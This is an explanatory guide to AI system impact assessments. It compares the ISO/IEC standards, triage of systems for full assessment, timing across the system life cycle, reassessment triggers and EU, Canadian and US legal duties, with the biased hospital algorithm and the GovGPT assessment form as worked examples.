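# AI System Impact Assessment: Finding and Escalating Harms During Development

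## What an AI system impact assessment is

An AI system impact assessment is a formal, documented process in which an organisation works out how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and societies, and acts on the findings. Impacts can be good or bad, and the bad ones are called harms. Companies and public bodies assess systems they build, sell or buy, ideally while they can still change the design or drop the project.

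One example of such harm comes from a commercial algorithm that US hospitals and insurers used to pick out patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in *Science* in 2019 that it was passing over Black patients. The algorithm was meant to find the people with the greatest medical needs, but it predicted how much each patient would cost. The US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm scored Black patients as healthier than they were. The researchers estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of flagged patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

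People could have foreseen this problem before the system was running. The developers knew from the start that they were predicting cost, and health researchers already knew that spending was unequal. But no one was responsible for asking who would lose out if cost did not reflect illness, or for answering that question. An impact assessment gives these two jobs to different people.

The hospital algorithm counts as an AI system even though it is not a chatbot. ISO/IEC's vocabulary standard, *Information technology* (2022), defines an AI system as any engineered system that generates content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The model, which turns a patient's records into a score, is one component of the system. Who sees the score and what they do with it matter just as much to the patient.

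### Two definitions

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write technical standards together, have published two different definitions of the assessment. The stronger one is in ISO/IEC 42001, their 2023 standard on how an organisation governs its AI work. It defines the assessment as a process by which impacts "are identified, evaluated and addressed", in the wording of an identical national edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). ISO/IEC 42005, the later guidance on the assessment itself, defines it only as a process by which impacts "are considered". The final draft used that wording, and the published text keeps it, as shown in the British edition, BSI's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact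 assessment* (2025).

The two definitions otherwise have much in common. Both describe a formal, documented process, and both cover organisations that develop, provide or use AI, so a hospital that buys an algorithm has impacts to assess, as does the algorithm's developer.

The verbs matter, though. Suppose the developer's team had met, noted in the minutes that cost might be a poor stand-in for illness, and shipped the product. The team would have considered the impact, so it could plausibly claim to have done an assessment under the wording of ISO/IEC 42005. It could not claim this under ISO/IEC 42001, because nobody judged how serious the problem was or did anything about it. Addressing a harm does not necessarily mean removing it. The team might have changed what the algorithm predicts or limited what hospitals could use it for, or a senior manager might have accepted the remaining harm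 and signed for it. Any of these leaves a response on file that an outsider can find and dispute. Someone judging an assessment can check whether each recorded harm has such a response.

The contrast between the definitions has limits, because a definition is not an instruction. ISO/IEC 42005 includes an approval process and measures to address harms, despite what its definition leaves out. The impact assessment clause in ISO/IEC 42001 is milder than that standard's definition. It requires the organisation to determine and document the consequences, and then to "consider" the results in its risk assessment. The obligation to act on them is in a separate clause on treating risks. An organisation can therefore identify a harm in its impact assessment but fail to carry it over into its risk process, even if it takes the stronger definition seriously.

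Neither definition covers timing, but an older one does. Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments*, quote the International Association for Impact Assessment, a professional body, on the need to consider a proposal's implications "while there is still an opportunity to modify (or even, if appropriate, abandon)" it. An assessment that begins after the buyer has signed the contract may come too late to do much good, even if it is formal and well documented.

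### How it differs from its neighbours

People often confuse four other activities with an impact assessment, partly because they use some of the same evidence.

A risk assessment estimates how likely and how serious uncertain events are, and compares them with what the organisation is prepared to accept. It includes risks to the organisation itself, such as a lawsuit. An impact assessment covers only effects on people and societies, including effects that are certain, such as the loss of jobs that a system is meant to replace.

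A model evaluation measures how well a model performs a task or tests whether it behaves in a particular way. The hospital algorithm could have passed one because it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, but the problem was what hospitals used the prediction for.

The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO/IEC 42001 defines an audit as a systematic and independent process for gathering evidence and determining how far something meets set criteria. An auditor might check that a company carried out its impact assessments properly. The assessors themselves need not be independent, and often work on the system they are assessing.

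A conformity assessment checks whether a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements, such as those in a law or standard. A system can meet every requirement and still cause harm that the people who wrote the requirements didn't anticipate.

In practice, impact assessment is less clearly defined. Stahl and colleagues found published impact assessment methods described as self-assessments, aids to an audit or forms of risk analysis. A document's title is a poor guide to which of these it is, so a reader has to look at the questions inside.

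### The life of an AI system

Assessments happen at particular points in a system's life, and the standards share a set of names for these points. ISO/IEC define a life cycle as the evolution of a system from conception to retirement, and divide it into stages.

At inception, an organisation decides what problem to solve and whether to go ahead. During design and development, it gathers data and builds the system. Verification then checks the system against its specification, while validation checks that it does what its users need, which a system built to a wrong specification may not do. Deployment puts the system into its working environment. In operation, people use the system and the organisation monitors it, and at retirement the organisation takes it out of service. The full list also includes two stages for systems already in use. In continuous validation, the organisation tests the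 running system repeatedly, and in re-evaluation, it reassesses whether the system still meets its goals.

Real projects do not move through the listed stages in a straight line. ISO/IEC 5338, a companion standard on life cycle processes, allows for this. Under its Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — AI System Life Cycle Processes* (2024), teams can repeat stages or return to earlier ones, such as going back to design after a disappointing validation. Some teams develop and operate a system at the same time. Even a system that has stopped learning needs continuous validation, because real-world conditions can come to differ from its training data.

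Two details in that standard matter for impact assessment. First, the choice between an AI system and a traditional one is a result of the inception stage, when it is still easy to decide against using AI. After a year of development that decision is harder, and the people who would have to make it have a year's work to defend. Second, separate organisations can own separate stages. A hospital that bought the patient-selection algorithm came in at deployment. It could test the product or turn it down, but it probably couldn't change what the algorithm predicted. The developer could have changed that easily but was further from the patients.

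### Where the method came from

Impact assessment is much older than the AI systems to which people now apply it. The US National Environmental Policy Act, which became law on 1 January 1970, required federal agencies to write a detailed statement of the environmental effects of major projects, and of the alternatives, before going ahead. It did not require them to choose the least damaging alternative. In 1989, the US Supreme Court held in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* that the Act prescribes a procedure but not a result, so an agency can comply by considering an impact without addressing it.

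Other fields also adopted impact assessments. Governments began using privacy impact assessments in the 1990s, and human rights impact assessments followed for business projects and trade agreements. Stahl and colleagues identify these two and environmental impact assessments as the main predecessors of the AI methods they studied.

Proposals for impact assessments of algorithms became more common around 2018, when the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, published a framework for public agencies that wanted to use automated decision systems. An agency would assess a system before acquiring it, involve affected communities, and repeat the assessment every couple of years. According to *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners and AI* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024), researchers in this period offered such assessments as a first step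 in self-regulation, as no law required them. Organisations tended to add them to existing privacy or data protection reviews, and only gradually came to treat them as a separate task.

Assessments also widened in scope, from the algorithm in early proposals to the whole system and its effects on society in later ones. Bogucka and colleagues see growing agreement that an assessment should concern a specific use. That seems right, because the same face-matching model can unlock a phone for its owner or search a crowd for a suspect, and these uses share few if any harms.

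Stahl and colleagues found 38 methods for AI impact assessment in a review that stopped collecting documents in September 2021. They searched four academic databases and three web search engines, and wrote to 242 organisations active in AI. They excluded most of the 181 documents they collected, usually because the documents were about using AI to help with another kind of assessment, such as an environmental one, or discussed AI impact assessment without explaining how to do it. Academic institutions wrote 16 of the 38 methods, public bodies nine, civil society five, companies or industry groups five, and standards and professional bodies three.

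The 38 methods ranged from short blog posts to elaborate manuals, and included some spreadsheets and online questionnaires. Most had recognisable steps, and many used a list of questions and involved people from outside the project team. The issues they covered varied more. Human rights came up most often, followed by ethical issues such as bias, and then privacy. Safety and security received less attention, few methods covered environmental effects, and jobs came up only a handful of times. Just one method separated short-term risks from medium- and long-term ones. Stahl and colleagues concluded that there was some convergence but no full agreement on content, structure or implementation.

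Their often-quoted figure of 38 is a count of published sets of instructions. It does not show how many organisations had followed any of them, and it would exclude any method that a company had not shared. The collection also closed before general-purpose chatbots reached the public. Three years later, Bogucka and colleagues still saw no consensus on what an assessment should contain or how to report it.

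Stahl and colleagues noted that AI impact assessments were rarely mandatory, but the EU's AI Act will require certain organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they deploy a high-risk system. According to Bogucka and colleagues, the duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk for life and health insurance. An amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force".

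### The three ISO standards

ISO/IEC (2025) published the first edition of ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard specifically for AI system impact assessment, on 28 May 2025. It is easy to confuse with two earlier standards that have similar numbers.

ISO/IEC 42001 specifies requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to govern its AI work. One of its many requirements is to carry out impact assessments. ISO/IEC 23894 gives organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI guidance on managing its risks. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on when to do an impact assessment, whom to put in charge and what to record. Its annexes include an example template, a taxonomy of harms and benefits, and advice on using the standard with the other two.

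"Guidance" here means recommendations rather than requirements. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation "shall" define a process for assessing consequences to people and societies. In standards language "shall" marks a requirement, so an organisation that ignores it does not conform. The equivalent sentence in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42005, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), is that an organisation "should" have a structured and consistent approach. "Should" marks a recommendation, so a certifier cannot fail an organisation for departing from it, whatever its reasons.

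A supplier can therefore hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, and a customer can ask to see it. If a supplier advertises certification to ISO/IEC 42005, which was not meant for certification, the customer would do better to ask for the impact assessment itself.

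## Deciding which systems to assess, and when

A large company or government department may have hundreds of AI systems, from a tool that tidies up meeting notes to one that ranks job applicants. A full assessment takes time from engineers, lawyers and managers, and few organisations will do one for the meeting-notes tool. They need triage, a short first check to decide whether a system needs a full assessment. Deciding when to do the full assessment is harder, because people learn most about a system once it has become hard to change.

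### Sorting systems with a short form

A triage form can be a page long. The team writes down what the system does, who acts on its output and what can happen to the people affected, and certain answers trigger a full assessment. *Understand your impact*, an Australian Government guide for businesses, lists occasions for checking a tool's impact, and this list would do as a first draft. The occasions include the start of planning, any expansion in how the business uses the tool, and any chance that it will influence hiring, pricing, access or eligibility.

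The same guide shows why the form has to cover how a system will be used. If a clothing store's chatbot gets the stock wrong, it's a nuisance to a shopper, but the same error from a pharmacy's chatbot could harm someone who needs prescription medicine. If both teams wrote only "customer service chatbot" on the form, a reviewer couldn't tell the two systems apart.

The wording of the questions also affects which systems get assessed. If asked "Does the system make clinical decisions?", the developers of the hospital algorithm could have answered no in good faith, because it forecast spending. If asked "Could the output affect who receives care?", they would have had to answer yes to be honest.

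An organisation may decide to carry out full assessments only on "high-risk" systems. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 allows this in clause 5.4.4, but advises the organisation to document what makes a system high-risk and what triggers an assessment. Without a written definition, each team decides for itself what the phrase means, often close to a launch date. An engineer may take "high-risk" to mean technically uncertain, while a lawyer takes it to mean likely to end in court. Neither is thinking about the people the system affects, such as a patient who misses out on extra care. A written definition also lets an outsider check the decision, so it should use criteria that a reviewer can verify. For example, a reviewer can check whether a system's output "affects who gets a job, a loan or medical treatment", but reasonable people could disagree about whether it "raises significant ethical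 issues".

Teams can start from an existing definition of a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two routes to high-risk status under the EU's AI Act. The first covers AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one, where the law requires a third party to check the product. The second covers uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. The US government has a similar category, "high-impact" AI, for its own agencies. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), agencies must look at how they use a system's outputs, whatever the underlying technology, and the high-impact categories include health and safety, critical infrastructure and access to government services.

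Copying only half of such a definition is risky. The law firm Gowling WLG warns in *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* that many organisations think only of regulated products and overlook how much ordinary business software Annex III covers, especially in human resources, personal insurance and financial risk scoring.

If triage clears a system, the form may be the only record that anyone considered its effects. The form should include a name, the date, the use the team described, the reason for the decision, and the changes that would reopen it.

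### How triage fails

The people who fill in a triage form are describing their own system, and they usually want it to pass. They can understate its effects without lying. For example, a team that has built software to rank job applicants can write that it "supports recruiters in reviewing applications", which can be true even if recruiters never open the lowest-ranked applications.

Whether AI that supports human hiring decisions counts as high-risk depends on the definition. In August 2026, the US Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, issued a memo on AI in hiring. The agency said that AI uses that support the evaluation of applicants probably fall outside the category that needs closer risk management (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*). The European Commission's *AI Act* overview, by contrast, gives CV-sorting software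 as an example of a high-risk use. Human involvement doesn't affect the classification under the draft guidelines, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems*. If a public hospital in Dublin and a federal agency in Washington bought the same software to rank applicants, probably only the hospital would have to treat it as high-risk.

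The EU's reasoning suits triage better than the American position does. The EU treats human oversight as a safeguard that a high-risk system must have, so a promise of oversight can't exempt a system from that category. This matters at triage because nobody has yet checked whether the oversight works. The American position still has some merit. If a recruiter actually reads every application, the software has less influence, and an organisation that fully assesses every minor tool will have less time for more important systems.

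The EU also has a loophole. Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider, meaning the company that puts a system on the market, exempt a system on the Annex III list, as Slaughter and May's *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines* notes. One ground is that the system performs only a preparatory task, and providers can read "preparatory" about as broadly as "supports". But the provider must document its reasoning before the system reaches the market. A system that profiles people can't qualify, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, so most software that ranks applicants probably can't use the exemption.

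A reviewer can get past most of a team's terminology by asking what share of low-ranked job applications recruiters open and how often anyone overrules the ranking. If both figures are close to zero, the software is making the decision, however the team describes it. These figures don't exist before launch, but the reviewer can still ask how many minutes a recruiter will have for each application.

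Deadlines can also tempt teams to reclassify a system so that requirements no longer apply to it. US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put risk management practices in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some had met the requirements, some were still working on them and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. Others had reclassified their use cases. A reclassification can be correct, but someone outside the team should review the reasons when a system loses its high-impact label just as the requirements take effect.

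Waivers can also undermine a good definition. Under the White House memorandum behind the US rules, an agency's chief AI officer can waive specific requirements if meeting them would increase overall risk or impede critical operations, according to Mondaq's *White House memorandum elaborates on prior executive order*. The Department of Homeland Security went further in October 2026, when it allowed its chief AI officer to waive any requirement in its directive, even for prohibited uses, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*. Anyone judging an organisation's triage should read the waiver clause as closely as the definition and ask how many waivers are in force.

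Triage can also send too many systems to full assessment. If the definition covers every system, reviewers start to skim and teams start to paste in answers from the last form. Fully assessing a harmless system wastes some staff time, but the assessors will notice the mistake. Clearing a harmful system is worse because nobody is due to look at it again. A sensible precaution is to pick a few cleared systems at random each year and check what people actually use them for.

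### Where one system ends and another begins

It isn't always obvious what to name as the system on a triage form. For example, a recruitment process might use one model to extract facts from CVs, another to score them, a third to draft rejection emails and an AI agent to book interviews for the remaining applicants. Most of these components would look harmless on separate forms, but all four help to produce the single outcome each applicant gets.

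Under ISO/IEC 42005, an organisation whose system consists of interconnected AI systems should consider whether to perform a single assessment. The EU's draft guidelines are firmer. As Arthur Cox summarises them, several systems count as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. This includes AI agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. According to Slaughter and May, the aim is to stop companies from avoiding the rules by dividing up a system.

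Teams can find the boundary of a system by starting with the affected person and working backwards. Everything that shapes what happens to that person belongs inside the boundary. In a hiring system, this includes the threshold for rejection and the recruiter who glances at the score. A component the team could swap without changing anyone's outcome, such as the server hosting provider, can usually stay outside.

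ISO/IEC 42005 also permits assessing a single component, for instance after a change to one model. It adds that changing a component can alter the impact of the whole system, so a component assessment should end with a check on the rest of the system. If the boundary is too wide, as in an assessment of "our AI platform", there are no particular users or affected people to consider, and the harms listed will be too vague for anyone to fix.

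General-purpose models are harder to assess because they have no single use. The developer of a large language model cannot list everyone it will affect. A company that builds a debt-collection service on the model can identify the people its service affects much more fully, but it doesn't know how the developer trained the model or where the model tends to fail. It makes sense for the developer to assess what all uses share, such as the model's capabilities and known weaknesses, along with the most likely sensitive uses. The company can then assess debt collection, drawing on the developer's assessment. ISO/IEC 42005 supports this division, since the scope of an assessment can describe the organisation's role, for example as a model provider or a service provider.

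EU law needs a way to assign responsibility when nobody has named a use for an AI system. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the supplier presents it as good for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the supplier's examples or marketing promote them.

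DLA Piper (2026), however, writes that the user of a tool such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot defines its intended purpose and may therefore take on a provider's obligations. The two positions are compatible in the clear cases. If a supplier has ruled out hiring in all its materials and an employer uses the tool to rank applicants anyway, the employer has changed the purpose and becomes the provider. If the supplier advertised the tool for hiring, the duties begin with the supplier. Responsibility is less clear when the supplier neither advertises nor rules out the use. The draft guidelines lean towards holding the supplier responsible in that case, particularly where the high-risk use is feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The draft may change, and even the final guidelines will not bind the courts.

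### What to do at each stage

Once an organisation knows what it is assessing, it can plan the work around the life of the system.

At inception, a team knows what problem it wants to solve and roughly whom the system would affect, but not how well the system will work. Almost everything is still easy to change, because only a proposal exists. The assessment should be short, covering the triage result, the people who could gain or lose, the assumptions behind the idea, and any findings that would make the team stop. For the hospital algorithm, writing down the assumption that patients who cost more are sicker might have been more useful than the rest of the document.

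In design and development the team has data, so it can test an assumption like that instead of debating it. The developers could have compared the past costs of equally ill Black and white patients before training any model. The team can also still fairly easily change what the model predicts, drop a data source or decide that an AI agent will have no access to the payment system. The team should do the first full assessment at this stage, with a rating and a proposed response for each possible harm. It should also turn the findings into tests, since the engineers are about to write tests anyway.

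Verification and validation provide the first solid evidence of how the system performs, and whether it performs worse for some groups of people. The team can still move a threshold, rewrite the instructions, narrow the permitted uses or postpone the launch, but changing what the model predicts now means rebuilding it. By the end of this stage, the assessment should include test results beside each finding and state the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the team has taken its measures. Whoever approves the launch needs both. Verification alone would have done little to reveal the problem with the hospital algorithm, because the algorithm predicted costs well. Validation could have revealed it if someone had checked whether the scores identified the sickest patients, which was what hospitals needed.

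A hospital that buys an AI system should assess its own use of it, because the developer may not have known which staff would see the system's scores, how rushed they would be or what languages their patients would speak. Even after buying the system, the hospital can decide who sees the scores, set up a way for patients to complain, or start with one ward. The assessment should end with a signed decision and a monitoring plan that lists the results that would make the hospital stop using the system. Ideally, it should begin before the hospital signs the contract, while the hospital can still ask the supplier for changes or decide not to buy.

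During operation, the organisation can see real effects in complaints, in staff decisions to override the system and in outcomes for different groups. But staff have by now built their routines around the system, and switching it off may hurt people who depend on it. The assessment's most useful output is a comparison of predicted harms with those that occurred, including any that nobody predicted. Continuous validation supplies regular figures for this comparison. Re-evaluation is the time to ask whether the system's goals still make sense.

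Retiring a system can also cause harm. If a clinic withdraws a translation tool, some patients lose the means to talk to their doctor. Decisions that staff made with a scoring system stay in force after the system is retired. The organisation can still choose when to retire a system, how much notice to give and what will replace it. A one-page assessment of who loses the service and what happens to the stored data and past decisions will often be enough.

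### Too early or too late

The technology scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. A new technology is easy to change, but people can't foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is entrenched and hard to change.

The same dilemma applies to assessments on a smaller scale. An early assessment involves a lot of guesswork, so a team may abandon a good idea over a harm that would never have happened, or approve a bad one because the harm is only hypothetical. A late assessment has much better evidence, but the people who receive it have already promised the product to customers, so they tend to prefer adding a warning label to redesigning the product.

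Repeating the assessment helps only if each round addresses the right questions. Even if the evidence is thin, the team should first settle the questions whose answers will be hard to reverse, such as what the system should predict, what data to collect and whether to use AI. The wording of an on-screen warning can wait until the team has watched people use the product. For each early guess, the team should write down what evidence would change its mind and when it will have that evidence. A specific plan such as "If equally ill patients turn out to have different costs, we will predict something else" is much harder to forget than a general worry about bias.

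An organisation can also gather evidence with a small trial. The US federal rules allow for this by exempting some pilot programmes. According to Mondaq, the pilot must be limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer must certify it, people must be able to opt in or out where possible, and the agency must apply the minimum practices where practicable. These are good conditions for a private company as well. The limit on duration may be the most important, because a pilot with no end date is a deployment that was never assessed.

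### When to assess again

An assessment describes a system at one moment, and systems change. Clause 5.4.2 of the final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 lists the changes that should make an organisation consider a reassessment:

- the intended use, including who the users are
- customers' expectations
- the system itself, including its data, complexity, type and performance
- the environment in which it operates
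- the wider context, including laws, contracts, internal policies, interested parties, and the places and sectors in which the organisation works or expects to work.

The organisation should then reassess the system before it makes the change. If the review starts after the release, reviewers can only approve what is already running or ask colleagues to take something away from customers.

However, the rule works only for changes that the organisation makes itself, and several on the list are outside its control. For example, a parliament may amend a law, or performance may decline because the hospital's patients no longer resemble those in the training data. The organisation can't delay these changes until a review is complete. Someone has to watch for them, and the organisation should decide in advance whether the system keeps running during the reassessment.

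The rule is harder to apply to systems that run on commercial language models. The supplier may release a new model every few weeks, and the team may add a tool or rewrite its instructions to the model at any time. If every change required a full reassessment, the next change would arrive before the review was finished, and staff would soon stop reporting changes. But the team can't ignore small changes either, because twenty of them can add up to a different system.

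ISO/IEC 42005 advises organisations to define when, and to what extent, they can reuse or revise an earlier assessment, so a team can sort changes into classes before they happen. For example, an energy company that moves its customer service agent to a new model with the same tools might rerun the tests behind its existing findings and revise the assessment only if a result crosses a set limit. If it gives the agent access to payment histories, it would reopen the findings on privacy. If it lets the agent disconnect a household's supply, it needs a full reassessment, because customers could then come to much greater harm. The tests for a new model should also cover things the old model couldn't do, because a more capable model may use the same tools in new ways.

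A company can assess a change before it takes effect only if it controls the timing, which it can't do if the supplier replaces the model automatically. The company should keep using the old version until it has finished testing the new one, or until the supplier withdraws the old one. It also needs a fixed date, perhaps twice a year, on which someone compares the whole assessment with the current system, because that is the best chance of noticing that many small changes have added up.

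Changing a system can also have legal consequences. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, the AI Act generally covers high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A supplier of an older system therefore needs a reliable record of its changes to know whether the Act applies.

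### What the law requires, and of whom

Several laws take the choice of timing partly out of the organisation's hands. They differ in who must assess and at what moment.

| Duty | Who must assess | When | Does it reach the developer during development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (EU AI Act, Article 27) | Certain organisations that use high-risk systems | Before first use, from 2 December 2027 | Only if the developer also uses the system |
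| Data protection impact assessment (EU GDPR, Article 35) | The organisation that decides why and how to process personal data | Before high-risk processing begins; already in force | Yes, if it trains or tests on personal data in a way likely to create high risk |
| Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making) | Federal departments | Before the system goes into production; already in force | Yes, if the department builds its own system |
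| Impact assessment for high-impact AI (US federal rules) | Federal agencies | Before deployment; agencies had to comply by 3 April 2026 | Only if the agency builds its own, or through its contracts |

The fundamental rights impact assessment is the newest of these, and the EU has already postponed it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026 and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that the amendment moved the rules for systems on the Annex III list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI in regulated products now begin on 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards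 for high-risk systems had come out by then.

Only some deployers, the AI Act's term for organisations that use an AI system, must carry out the assessment: public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain lenders and insurers. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 96*, a passage of the Act that explains the duty, gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of areas where private firms provide public services. Most private employers do not have this duty. A supermarket chain that sorts CVs with AI, for example, would be using a high-risk system but would not have to carry out this assessment, though data protection law may well require it to do one.

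The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* specifies what the deployer must describe. The list includes:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the groups of people likely to be affected, and the specific risks of harm to them
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

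The duty applies to the first use. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or one by the provider. The deployer must update any details that go out of date. It must also send the results to the national authority that supervises the market.

On 16 November 2026, the Commission published a draft of the template that deployers will have to use. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the draft follows the structure of Article 27 and comes with a notice explaining who must do the assessment and when. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027, and the Commission has invited deployers to test the template on one of their own systems. Organisations that expect to have to do the assessment can use the draft for practice, but the questions are likely to change.

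The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires an organisation to do a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. A company that trains a model on medical records may therefore need to do one before training starts, long before it has a product. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, combines the data protection and fundamental rights assessments. It has an entry on whether it is lawful to process the data to train AI. Once an organisation has described its project, it does a triage step to check whether it needs either assessment.

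The two EU assessments overlap, and regulators are trying to spare organisations from doing the same work twice. The amended Article 27 lets a deployer refer to its data protection assessment or copy in the relevant parts. *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation* (Liebermann, 2026) reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, issued a draft template for data protection assessments in April 2026. A deployer should still be careful about how much it copies, because its data protection assessment may contain little about a patient who is disadvantaged by a lawful use of data.

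Canada handles timing better than the others. Its directive requires federal departments to assess a system before it goes into production, using a questionnaire whose total score determines the system's impact level. The government advises departments to complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch. This lets a department assess the system while it can still change its plans, then check whether it built what it had described. The department must also publish the result and update it when the system's functions or scope change.

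In the US, the rules cover only the federal government's own use of AI. Mondaq's *Watch what the federal government does, not what it says* lists seven minimum practices for high-impact AI, including testing and an impact assessment before deployment, and ongoing monitoring afterward. According to DLA Piper, an agency that cannot comply must stop using the system. This gives the assessment more force than most, at least for agencies without a waiver.

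Most of these duties apply late in the process for anyone who wants to change a design. A city council that assesses a system it has bought just before first use may find a serious flaw that only the supplier can fix. The AI Act also places duties on the supplier, which must assess the intended use before putting the system on the market, according to Arthur Cox. Starting on the dates set in the amendment, the provider of a high-risk system must also manage its risks throughout the life cycle, including development. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have such duties, under rules that began to apply in August 2025. According to the European Commission's guidance on AI agents, these developers must consider how autonomously a model can act and how people might use it in agents.

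None of this obliges a supplier to write the assessment that the council needs. But the council may rely on the supplier's assessment if there is one, and it can require one in the contract. A developer that expects to sell to public bodies, banks or insurers therefore has a commercial reason to assess its system during design, well before any customer has to assess it.

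## Describing the system and finding possible harms

A team can only look for harms in a system it understands, so the assessment document starts by describing the system. Clause 6 of ISO/IEC 42005 covers this document. On the contents page of the ISO/IEC edition, the clause's headings run from scope, the system, data, and algorithms and models to the deployment environment, interested parties, impacts and measures. The section on benefits and harms is the longest, at about three pages.

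Companies have published templates that cover similar topics. Microsoft's (2022) guide to its template uses the example of an invented hospital system that predicts how long each surgery patient will stay, so that staff can allocate beds and schedule nurses. *Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT* (Whitman, Atkinson and Garland, 2024) applies the same template to a real project, a pilot chatbot that answered the public's questions about New Zealand government services. Officials released the completed form under the country's Official Information Act but withheld the table of harms, so outsiders can't judge that part. Several of the other answers are examples of what to avoid.

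### What to write in the document

The scope states which system, version, uses and places the assessment covers, and what it leaves out. For the hospital system, a team might write that it is assessing the prediction model and the screen ward managers see, at two named hospitals, and that a separate assessment covers nurse scheduling. Writing only "the patient flow platform" would be too vague, because a reader couldn't tell whether anyone had thought about the nurses.

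Microsoft advises describing the system in simple, specific language for a reader who has a basic understanding of AI but knows nothing about the system. For example, the description could say that the system takes a patient's medical history and type of surgery, predicts the number of days until discharge, and shows that number beside the patient's name. This is better than "an AI-powered solution that optimises hospital resources", which doesn't help that reader.

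The description should include planned features. Whitman and colleagues listed real-time speech and possibly a digital avatar among GovGPT's planned features. Later in the form, they marked a question about disclosing AI-generated audio and video as not applicable, partly because the chatbot "will not contain audio, video or image outputs". A reviewer with no technical knowledge could catch this inconsistency by comparing the two answers.

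The statement of purpose explains why people need the system. Microsoft's prompts cover who will use it, how they do the task now, what value it should deliver and how that improves on current practice. The team also has to explain why the system suits its purpose, which includes stating what its outputs represent. Microsoft gives the example that pictures of people smiling are a poor guide to emotion because they show an expression rather than a feeling. The team behind the algorithm that passed over Black patients would have had to state that its outputs represented future cost, not medical need.

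Claims about performance need evidence, such as an experiment or a survey of users. The GovGPT form includes no test result to support its claim that the chatbot handles queries "much more effectively and quickly than existing tools".

Microsoft's guide defines an intended use as who will use the system, for what and where. Bogucka and colleagues' template has a fuller list: the purpose, the technical capability, the sector, the user and the subject, meaning whoever the system affects. The subject is an important addition because "Hospital staff use predictions to allocate beds" is a complete intended use under Microsoft's definition, but it doesn't mention patients.

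GovGPT had one intended use, for anyone in New Zealand looking for answers from government websites. This is too broad to help identify harms. A public servant who gets a wrong answer may recognise the mistake, while someone who gets a wrong answer about a benefit may never apply for it. Microsoft advises teams to separate uses that have different tasks or goals, because they are likely to cause different harms.

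Unintended uses include reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the developer doesn't want but could predict from how people behave. A team that writes only "users must follow our terms of service" hasn't considered who might break them. Microsoft suggests listing every use the team can think of, however outlandish, and sorting the list afterwards. In its hospital example, insurers could refuse to pay for days beyond the predicted stay, and staff could turn patients away when the system predicts a full ward. The team then checks for restricted uses, which law, policy or a contract limits, and sensitive uses, which can do significant harm to people or society. The hospital team decides that all its uses are sensitive, including the intended ones.

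The data entry should cover where the data came from, whom they describe, who is missing and what each field actually measures. For Microsoft's hospital system, a good entry would include the fact that it was trained on records from a single hospital, and perhaps a warning that length of stay depends partly on whether a patient has someone at home to help. Describing the data as "a large, representative dataset" is uninformative unless the team adds whom it represents.

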